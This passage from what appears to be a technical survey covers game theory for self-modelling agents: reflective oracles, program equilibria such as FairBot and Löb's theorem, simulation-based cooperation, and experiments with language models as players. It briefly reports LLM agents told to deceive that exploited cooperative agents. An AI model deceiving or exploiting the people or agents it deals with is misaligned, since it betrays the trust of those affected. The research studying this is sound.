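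Foster and Young extended the argument to players who plan ahead, and to any learning rule. They also note that an outside observer may not see this problem. If each player responds to how often the other has made each move in the past, the long-run frequencies in matching pennies converge to fifty-fifty, even though neither player ever learns to predict the other's next move.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

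A player can try to predict an opponent by running the opponent's program. If both players do this, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on, so neither ever moves. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this regress with a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions of the form "Does program $T$, on input $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$. Unlike an ordinary oracle, it must also answer correctly about programs that consult it.

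A program can query the oracle about itself, which may seem to make such an oracle impossible. For example, a program can ask whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the right answer was no. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the right answer was yes.

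If the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$. If $r$ is below 1/2, then $1 - r$ is above 1/2, so the oracle must always answer yes, which is a contradiction. If $r$ is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer no, which is also a contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes with probability 1/2. This is consistent because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may randomise. If the program asked about a threshold of 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.2.

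Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must treat the remaining 0.2 as if the program had output 0 or 1. Its answer switches from yes to no at some threshold between 0.3 and 0.5, which a program can find by repeatedly halving the range. A player can use the same search to find its opponent's action probabilities to any precision without simulating the opponent.

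To choose between two actions, a player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(V_1 - V_2 + 1)/2$, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values of the actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. It takes the first action if the answer is yes and the second if the answer is no. If the actions are equally good, the player loses nothing whichever answer the oracle gives.

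In a single round of matching pennies, let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. Player 1 wants to match, so heads is worth $y$ and tails $1 - y$, and it asks the oracle whether $y$ is greater than 1/2. Player 2 wants to mismatch and in effect asks whether $1 - x$ is greater than 1/2. If $y$ were above 1/2, player 1 would always show heads, so player 2 would always show tails, and $y$ would be 0. If $y$ were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make it 1. So $y$ must be exactly 1/2, and so must $x$. The players reach this Nash equilibrium because the oracle breaks their ties at the only rates consistent with its answers.

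Fallenstein and colleagues showed that a reflective oracle can be used to find Nash equilibria in any normal-form game. Conversely, for suitable finite sets of questions, they constructed games whose equilibria give an oracle's answers.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues first applied reflective oracles to the grain of truth problem in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2016 paper, concluded in 2025 that it had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one.

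Their class consists of every strategy that a program can carry out with coin flips and one reflective oracle shared by all the players. It includes all computable strategies, as well as a best response for every player in every computable game, as long as the other players' strategies belong to the class. A player's program can use the oracle to work out its personal environment and the value of each action, and then query it with the tie-breaking question.

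A player that doesn't know its opponents' strategies needs to predict them with a mixture of all the possibilities. Wyeth and colleagues constructed a strategy $\zeta$ that belongs to the class and gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. A player can therefore predict each opponent as if it were playing $\zeta$, and its best response to $\zeta$ is also in the class. Every player has a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In any computable repeated game with known payoffs, such players eventually play almost as they would in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care very little about the future, they end up close to fifty-fifty between heads and tails, although a Bayesian player never has a reason to prefer randomising.

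The result avoids Nachbar's theorem by violating his condition on deterministic counterparts. The class contains a strategy that, in round $t$, consults the oracle about the $t$-th program in a list of all programs and does the opposite of what that program would. Any deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, and in the round matching its position it takes an action that the contrary strategy never takes.

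The reply to Foster and Young has two parts. First, their payoffs are arbitrary real numbers, whereas this theory covers only games that a program can generate. Second, the oracle decides how to complete the programs in the mixture that never finish, which gives it enough influence over the players' expected values to make two of them exactly equal. This reply is sound within the theory, but it depends on an oracle that can balance those values with infinite precision. Foster and Young's result still applies to players who have no such oracle and whose payoffs are drawn from a continuous range.

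We can at least approximate the device, because Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Their procedure lists all possible questions. At stage $k$ it looks for answers to the first $k$ questions among the multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs the programs concerned for at most $k$ steps to check that nothing contradicts those answers. It then refines the answers and adds the next question, backtracking whenever it reaches a dead end. Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, so every answer eventually settles, though the procedure doesn't indicate when. If the players share an oracle of this kind, the strategies in the class are therefore limit computable too, unlike AIXI itself.

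Kusum's work suggests that prediction with a reflective oracle can succeed even when part of the data lies outside the class. For example, every second bit of a sequence might repeat the one before it, while the other bits come from a source that no program could describe. Earlier researchers showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule. Kusum proved that the reflective version learns all computable rules of this kind, including rules that only give upper and lower limits on a probability. Her theorems are about predicting sequences rather than playing games, but many opponents would behave like such sequences, following a rule in some situations and being unpredictable in others.

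### Beliefs that a player never tests

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires the players to know what game they are playing. Without that knowledge, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues demonstrate this with two Bayesian players in repeated matching pennies who don't know the rules, or even that there is an opponent. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two rounds in three, though either player could win every round by adapting to the other.

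They fail to adapt because each has a *dogmatic* prior, which gives a high probability to "hell", a state with a reward of 0 for ever, if the player departs from its habit. Suppose player 2 believes that a different move would lead to hell with probability $d$ and would otherwise let it win every round from then on. Its expected reward per round is $1 - d$ if it departs from the habit and 1/3 if it doesn't, so it never tries anything else if $d$ is above 2/3. Evidence can't correct this belief, because as long as player 2 keeps showing heads, the hypothesis that includes hell makes the same predictions as the truth, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. Player 2 may therefore lose two rounds in three for ever even if it gives the truth a substantial probability.

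A player that knew the rules of matching pennies could not fall into this trap. Whatever it believes about its opponent, it must expect at least one side of the coin to win with probability 1/2 or more, so it would never settle for 1/3. A player that doesn't know the rules has no such guarantee.

One solution is *Thompson sampling*. The player draws an environment at random, with probability equal to its current belief in that environment, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then draws again. Each commitment lasts until the rewards still to come carry only a small fraction of the total weight, which takes 22 steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of one tenth. The player lowers this fraction over time, so its commitments get longer. If player 2 gives hell a probability of 0.95, it will still draw a harmless environment about once in twenty draws, show tails, and learn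 that nothing terrible happens.

Wyeth and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling over all environments computable with the shared oracle is itself computable with that oracle, if the player's prior weights are suitably computable and add up to 1. If every player uses it, then in any computable game, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a given player is using an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know the game, the number of opponents or whether there are any. With the right oracle, all of this is limit computable.

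The guarantee is limited because it compares a player only with the best it could still do after the same history. If hell exists, a Thompson sampler will probably enter it eventually, whereas the cautious Bayesian would stay out. Every policy earns 0 in hell, so the sampler's policy is then a best response and the theorem still holds. Players also learn only about situations that arise, so they may respond badly in others. Convergence does not guarantee a good outcome either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) points out that two Thompson samplers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may end up defecting for ever, since that is also an equilibrium. Whether they do depends on their priors and on chance.

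### The same stuff, on separate sides

With a reflective oracle, the players and the game all run on the same kind of machine. A player can have an exactly correct model of a world that contains another player as powerful as itself, whereas AIXI could only consider worlds that were simpler to compute than it was. A player can also represent an opponent that represents it, without the cut-off that interactive POMDPs need to stop this nesting at some level.

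Each player is still separate from its world, however. The possible actions, the possible percepts and the number of players are all fixed before play begins, even if the players don't know how many there are. Nothing in the game can alter a policy $\pi_i$. A player in hell gets no more rewards, but its policy keeps running, much as the disabled warehouse robot keeps sending commands to motors that don't move. Thinking still takes no game time, because the oracle replies at once and the game waits while a player asks any number of questions. Limit computability doesn't change this, since the approximation can take any amount of time, with no guarantee about the answers available when a move is due.

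The shared oracle is a new idealisation. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same one, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption matters because a game such as Chicken has several equilibria, and different reflective oracles can favour different ones. If both drivers consult the same oracle, their predictions of each other agree. If driver 1's oracle predicts that driver 2 will swerve, while driver 2's predicts that driver 1 will, both go straight and crash. In a game that the players know, a shared oracle therefore serves part of the purpose of Aumann's signalling device by determining which equilibrium they expect.

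The agents also still choose independently. If two copies of one reflective program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each can consult the oracle about the other, both defect, because each holds the other's probability of cooperating fixed, as the cancellation in the personal environment requires. Two later designs, Self-AIXI and joint AIXI, also predict their own actions, and in Meulemans and colleagues' embedded equilibria those predictions can inform an agent's beliefs about others. In the game that Wyeth and colleagues analyse, each copy knows exactly what the other will do, but this doesn't help either copy cooperate.

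## Games between programs that can read each other

Players who share a reflective oracle can know exactly what their opponents will do, but a player who switches policies doesn't change anyone else's action in that round. In a *program game*, switching can change the other players' actions, because each player submits a computer program that receives the source code of the others as input. The program's output is the player's move in an ordinary strategic game. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee described games like this in the 1980s, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave them their usual form.

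Tennenholtz started from von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions that a computer can run and a file that other programs can read. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs, so no player can gain by switching programs while the others keep theirs.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma compares its own file with its opponent's, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Later writers call it CliqueBot.

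Suppose both players submit CliqueBot and the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before. The files match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program instead, the files differ, CliqueBot defects, and that player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

Checking this equilibrium still means varying one player's choice while holding the other's fixed, but each choice is now a program, which can act differently against different opponents. No player can defect against CliqueBot while it cooperates. The argument also works for causal decision theorists, unlike the argument for cooperating with a copy, because submitting a different program causes CliqueBot to defect. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) draws a similar contrast with superrational players.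 In a program game, the two programs might not have matched if one player had chosen differently, and CliqueBot's threat to defect depends on that possible mismatch.

The same trick works in other games. A player's *threat point* is the most it can get when all the others try to keep its payoff down. Tennenholtz proved that if some combination of independent strategies gives every player at least its threat point, some program equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs. All the players submit the same program, which plays the agreed strategy if all the submitted programs match and otherwise punishes the player whose program is different. In Aumann's version of chicken, a driver whose opponent always goes straight can get 2 by swerving, so 2 is the threat point. Both drivers can therefore swerve in equilibrium and get 6 each, which is more than the 5 they averaged with the signalling device.

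Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so. Two programs that ignore their input and always defect are best responses to each other. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that any Nash equilibrium in which players don't randomise is also the outcome of a program equilibrium.

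The main weakness of CliqueBot is its test for identical text. If two programmers write it independently and one of them adds a space, the two versions defect against each other, although both programmers wanted to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it could include only programs they had thought of in advance.

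### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Two programs that run each other fall into the endless regress that reflective oracles avoid, so FairBot, a program by Barasz and colleagues, instead looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. Peano arithmetic is a standard theory of the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms of Peano arithmetic prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, which Barasz and colleagues call being *unexploitable*.

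It is harder to see what FairBot does against another FairBot. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, gives the answer. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $\varphi$ has a proof in a formal system $S$, and $S \vdash \varphi$ to mean that $S$ proves $\varphi$. For any $S$ that includes Peano arithmetic,

$$\text{if } S \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } S \vdash \varphi.$$

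The condition is that $S$ can prove "if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true". A consistent system can't prove this for every statement, though it may look trivial. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the case where $\varphi$ is a contradiction. The condition then amounts to $S$ proving its own consistency, and the theorem implies that such a system also proves a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

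To prove Löb's theorem, we construct a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true". Gödel's methods make such self-reference possible. We reason inside $S$ and suppose that $\psi$ has a proof. Then $S$ can also prove that $\psi$ has a proof, and the two proofs together yield a proof of $\varphi$. By the condition of the theorem, $\varphi$ is true. We have shown that if $\psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true. This is equivalent to $\psi$, so we have proved $\psi$. Since $\psi$ has a proof, $\varphi$ follows.

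Barasz and colleagues apply this to two FairBots with different code, to show that the result doesn't depend on a match. Let $A$ be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and $B$ be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". If $A$ has a proof, FairBot 2 will find it and cooperate, so $\Box A \to B$. In the same way, $\Box B \to A$. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would contain a proof of each, so

$$\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B).$$

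Let $A$ and $B$ be the statements that the first and second FairBot cooperate. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so if Peano arithmetic proves $A \land B$, then $A \land B$ is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the source code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it also proves $A \land B$. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. The two FairBots can use different formal systems, provided that both systems include a common core in which the argument works.

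A program's behavior depends heavily on how its test is phrased. A program that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects sounds more trusting than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other, because the argument above now yields a proof that both defect. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when this program meets FairBot, which had been an open problem for versions that limit the length of proofs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces the other program. The same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length, so the two programs always take opposite actions against each other. FairBot is unexploitable, so it can't cooperate while its opponent defects. It therefore defects, and the other program cooperates.

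A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a limit. If FairBot considers only proofs of up to $k$ symbols and $k$ is tiny, it finds nothing and defects against its copy. The theorem shows that once $k$ is large enough, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate instead of searching up to the limit in vain.

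FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' *PrudentBot* avoids this with an additional test. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

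The additional test needs more powerful axioms. FairBot defects against a defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that this search will fail without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in a stronger system, which adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom. When proof length is limited, the only substitute for the stronger system is a longer search. Duclaux and colleagues report that nobody yet knows whether PrudentBot cooperates with its copy if it uses the same limit for both tests. A proof that it cooperates would settle an open question about how many symbols it takes to prove that no short proof ends in a contradiction.

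Proof search is also impractical. Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about the programs instead of running them, because the searches would take far too long. And if the opponent is a large neural network, there may be no usable proof to find.

### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem helps a program reason about its opponent, but it can mislead a program that reasons about its own options. In another version of Demski and Garrabrant's choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, the agent uses proofs instead of conditional probabilities. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays it whichever bill it takes. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get $x$, and if I take the ten, I get $y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

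Let $\varphi$ be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". Suppose that $\varphi$ has a proof. Given enough time, the agent will find it and take the five. It then gets 5, so the first part of $\varphi$ is true. The second part is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten and an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if $\varphi$ has a proof, $\varphi$ is true. The agent's axioms can prove this from its code, so by Löb's theorem they also prove $\varphi$. The agent finds this proof and takes the five instead of the ten.

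Every step is valid and $\varphi$ is true, but the agent wrongly treats the claim about the ten as a description of what would happen if it took the ten.

The same thing happens in program games. In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They stated that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program once its search limit is large enough. If the program found a proof of the "if" statement, it would defect, and the statement would be true because the program did not cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, whatever the opponent's code is.

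A related program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This program is safe because it cooperates when it finds a proof, which makes the "if" part true, so its opponent cooperates too. FairBot avoids the problem because it tests only the opponent's action. The person who submits a program also avoids it, because they choose from outside the game.

### Cooperation by simulation

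*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) introduces a program that can simulate its opponent without getting stuck in an endless loop. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, program 1 may simulate program 2, which may simulate program 1, and so on, but every run has a chance $\varepsilon$ of ending the chain. The number of runs $N$ in a chain, including the original one, therefore has a geometric distribution:

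$$\Pr(N = n) = (1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}\varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a chain has 20 runs on average, of which 19 are simulations. About half of all chains end within 14 runs, and about 0.6 per cent have more than 100. The last run cooperates without starting another simulation, the run that called it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both programs therefore always cooperate.

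To see why nobody gains by submitting something else, suppose that an opponent defects against Oesterheld's program with probability $d$. A simulation of the opponent defects with the same probability, so Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability $1 - (1-\varepsilon)d$. The opponent's expected payoff is

$$2\big(1 - (1-\varepsilon)d\big) + d = 2 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)d,$$

which falls as $d$ rises if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an unconditional defector gets 1.1 and Oesterheld's program gets 0.95. The program is therefore slightly exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates without checking. Oesterheld compares it to tit-for-tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round.

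Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that simulation treats two programs the same if they act the same, and that it works on neural networks too complicated for proofs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld asked whether the simulation-based and proof-based approaches are compatible. Löb's theorem suggests that they are. Suppose there is a proof that Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. Oesterheld's program then cooperates whether or not it simulates FairBot. So if the statement that it is certain to cooperate is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

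With three players, the chain becomes a tree. If a program simulates both of its opponents whenever it doesn't cooperate outright, each run leads to $2 - 2\varepsilon$ further runs on average. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ that is 1.9, which gives an average of more than 600 runs ten levels down. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below $\varepsilon$, and this count limits the depth of its simulations. It passes each program it simulates a shortened sequence, which gives a lower count, so the tree can't grow forever. With this shared sequence, simulation achieves almost all the payoff combinations in Tennenholtz's theorem, namely those that give each player strictly more than their threat point. Cooper and colleagues also proved that without shared randomness, no simulation-based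 program can match the full theorem. Like Aumann's device, the sequence is an additional channel that the modeller has to provide.

### Players who see only part of each other

Full access to source code is an extreme case. In the late 2010s, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass studied *translucent* players, who think that if they switched strategies, the others might notice and switch too. Suppose your partner in the prisoner's dilemma intends to cooperate, but would detect your switch to defection with probability $q$ and then defect as well. Switching gives you $3(1-q) + q = 3 - 2q$ on average, and cooperating gives you 2, so defection has no advantage once $q$ reaches 1/2.

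Partial information about an opponent's program is useful only if it depends on what the program is going to do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that takes any action but looks the same to the opponent, then the outcomes of program equilibria in which nobody randomises are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player could swap a cooperative program for an indistinguishable one that defects, and the opponent would still cooperate. The same problem arises when an opponent tests a program on a list of inputs, if the program can tell the real game from a test.

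Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much information cooperation requires. They used eight programs, including FairBot with a length limit, and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Each program received a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, and cooperated if the total probability of those it would cooperate with was high enough. With full information, every population they simulated ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With less information, there was a sharp threshold. When programs required an 80 per cent probability that their opponent was acceptable, and the information was based on how programs behave, removing 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity left only mutual defection. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty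 needed full information. These figures assume one answer to the open question about proof lengths. Under the other answer, cooperation still prevails when programs have a lot of information, but no single threshold separates the two outcomes.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues let each program see only one number, which measures how different the two programs are. For example, both players might submit a program that cooperates if this number is at most 0.1 and defects otherwise. If any program that defects would push the number above 0.1, a player who defects will face defection in return. This again depends on the measure, because a player who can defect without changing the number can exploit the other.

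*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity differently. It defines a *similarity equilibrium*, in which players no longer treat their choices as independent. A player who considers switching strategies expects the other player to make the same switch with probability $b$. Starting from mutual cooperation, switching to defection gives $3 - 2b$ instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if $b$ is at least 1/2. Starting from mutual defection, switching to cooperation gives $2b$ instead of 1, so mutual defection stops being an equilibrium when $b$ is above 1/2. In a program game, by contrast, mutual defection is always an equilibrium. The algebra is the same as for translucent players, but a translucent player's partner reacts to a leaked switch, whereas in a similarity equilibrium one player's switch is only evidence of the other's.

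The concept is based on how language models reason. In an experiment, nine models played a single prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar they were to their opponent, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Each model made ten decisions at each of eleven levels of similarity. Six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent, in seven decisions out of ten, and not at all at 100 per cent. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. The models did not look closely at where the score came from. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were pure noise and so were no help in predicting what the opponent would do.

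### What thinking costs

In all these games, programs can read, prove and simulate without reducing their payoffs. In 2023 Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another before acting. For example, suppose an investor can trust a broker or walk away. If the investor trusts the broker and the broker is honest, both gain 1. If the broker cheats, the investor loses 1 and the broker gains 2. Without simulation, the broker would cheat, so the investor walks away and both get 0.

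Now suppose the investor can pay 0.1 to find out what the broker's program will do. The broker can't always be honest in equilibrium, because the investor would then stop paying for simulations and the broker would start to cheat. The broker is honest with probability 0.9. Trusting blindly is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the investor. Simulating first is also worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because the investor avoids being cheated but pays the fee. If the investor simulates half the time, the broker gets 1 on average from either honesty or cheating. Both players do much better than without simulation, but some cheating remains as long as simulation costs something.

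Economists had earlier studied games in which players prefer simpler strategies. In the 1980s Ariel Rubinstein modelled the players of a repeated game as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the opponent's last move determines the next state. A grim trigger needs two states, one that cooperates and one that defects for ever. When two grim triggers meet, neither enters the defecting state, so a player with even a slight preference for fewer states does better with a one-state machine that always cooperates. That machine cannot punish defection, so the other player then does better to defect, and cooperation is no longer stable.

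Halpern and Pass generalised this in their *machine games*, where players choose programs and their payoffs depend on both the moves and how much computation the programs use. Some of these games have no equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, slightly more is deducted from a player's payoff for running a program that randomises than for one that always makes the same move. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move earns at least as much on average as randomising, before the deduction, and has less deducted, so neither player should randomise. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by changing theirs.

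The same kind of charge undermines cooperation between programs. Suppose that every run of a program, simulated or not, reduces the payoff of the player who started the chain by 0.01. Two of Oesterheld's programs with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ then get 2 − 20 × 0.01 = 1.80 each on average. A player who submits an unconditional cooperator instead gets 1.99, because the opponent's program still cooperates. The opponent then does better by defecting. FairBot has the same weakness if proof search also reduces the payoff. PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator but cooperates with FairBot, so a player can switch to FairBot and avoid the charge for PrudentBot's additional test. CliqueBot defects against every program except copies of itself, so two CliqueBots remain in equilibrium as long as comparing the files reduces the payoff by less than 1. The other programs are more robust because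 they cooperate with some programs that differ from them, but this also lets a player skip checks without being punished.

### Language models as programmers

For a long time, people had little success writing programs that analyse arbitrary opponents. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the three best programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models can read code that nobody designed for easy analysis, so researchers have begun to use them as players.

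Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand such programs. They showed the models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden, and 84 per cent when random strings replaced every name in the code.

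The model Kimi K2 then wrote programs for two games, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game that Foerster and colleagues had used. In each of ten runs, two agents submitted programs ten times. Each program received its opponent's code. Before writing its next program, each agent could also study the opponent's previous one and the results so far. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

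The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round of submissions and much less afterwards. The agents had learned to adapt between rounds instead, and more than 90 per cent of the later programs showed some link to the opponent's previous one. Over time, the programs became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, where they moved towards variants of tit-for-tat, and more complex in the Coin Game. One deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated its opponent's best reply to each possible move. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately.

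Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used these payoffs to predict which kind of agent would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative agents and deceptive agents each formed a stable population. So the models wrote programs that sustain cooperation, but mostly through reciprocity over repeated play, which doesn't need readable code. The experiments don't show whether models would cooperate in a single round, where a program can respond to its opponent only by reading the opponent's code.

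Glass's tournament does involve single decisions, but no programs. Nine players each wrote a strategy in ordinary English for splitting a sum of money, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' texts and decided whether one player would share with the other or keep everything. The winner was "Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it. Always keeping everything came last, and always sharing came second to last. With two Mirrors, as with two FairBots, sharing and keeping are both consistent. No theorem determines which occurs here, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. A judge like this ignores differences in wording that would defeat CliqueBot, but cooperation then depends on how the judge reads the rules.

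### Readable, but not writable

Program games put each player's policy into the world as a file that others can read, whereas in a stochastic game no player's policy is part of the state. But the file is read-only, so CliqueBot can lower a deviating player's payoff but can't change that player's program. If programs could also edit each other, a player could no longer be sure which program would act on its behalf.

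A program's reasoning also stays outside the game, except in models that penalize computation. A proof search may examine an astronomical number of proofs while the opponent waits. Tennenholtz avoids the question of how long to wait by allowing only programs without loops, and Oesterheld's note suggests treating a program that never finishes as if it had defected. Simulating a program doesn't add a player to the game either. The simulated copy reasons just as the original does, but it has no payoff of its own and vanishes when the simulation ends.

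The people or agents who submit the programs are outside the world being modeled. Nobody can read them, and each can choose any program while the other's submission stays the same. This assumption is reasonable for two strangers but doubtful for two people who ask the same language model to write their programs. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, Kimi K2 wrote the programs for both sides. A change to that model could change both submissions at once, so the question of how copies should reason arises again for the programmers.

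## Bayesian agents that count themselves as part of the world

Two programmers who use the same language model have reason to expect their programs to be alike, but Nash equilibrium gives them no way to use this expectation. An agent could use it if it had beliefs about its own behaviour and let them affect its beliefs about others. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a theory of learning agents that do this. The theory is easiest to understand through two variants of AIXI that also predict their own actions.

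### Self-AIXI and joint AIXI

Elliot Catt, Marcus Hutter and others introduced *Self-AIXI* in 2023. Like AIXI, it averages over a list of possible environments, and this average is $\xi$. It also keeps a list of policies that it might itself be running, with an average $\zeta$. At each step it chooses

$$a_t \in \arg\max_a\, Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h_{<t}, a),$$

where $Q$ is the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ now and afterwards behaving as $\zeta$ predicts.

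This rule improves on the agent's habits by only one step, but the habits also improve. Once $\zeta$ has learned to predict one-step planning, a one-step improvement on $\zeta$ amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI ends up behaving like AIXI if two conditions hold. Its beliefs about itself must contain a grain of truth, and it must not stand to lose much more from imperfect planning after an unusual action than after its usual ones. They conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses meet the second condition. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this by constructing, for any fixed number of planning steps, a computable environment and a universal prior for which the agent never learns to respond optimally to its own beliefs. They credit Cole Wyeth with pointing out the failure for Self-AIXI at about the same time, though without a full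 proof.

Self-AIXI holds independent beliefs about its own policy and its environment. It updates the former only on its actions and the latter only on its percepts. So if it learns that it tends to cooperate, its estimate of an opponent that runs the same code does not change.

*Joint AIXI*, which Wyeth and Hutter defined in 2025, uses a single list of hypotheses for both actions and percepts. It treats their alternating history as one sequence and predicts it with Solomonoff's universal distribution $\xi_U$. It plans using the conditional probabilities $\xi_U(e_t \mid h_{<t}, a_t)$ as its model of the environment. An action raises the weight of every hypothesis that predicted it, and therefore also the weight of that hypothesis's prediction about the next percept.

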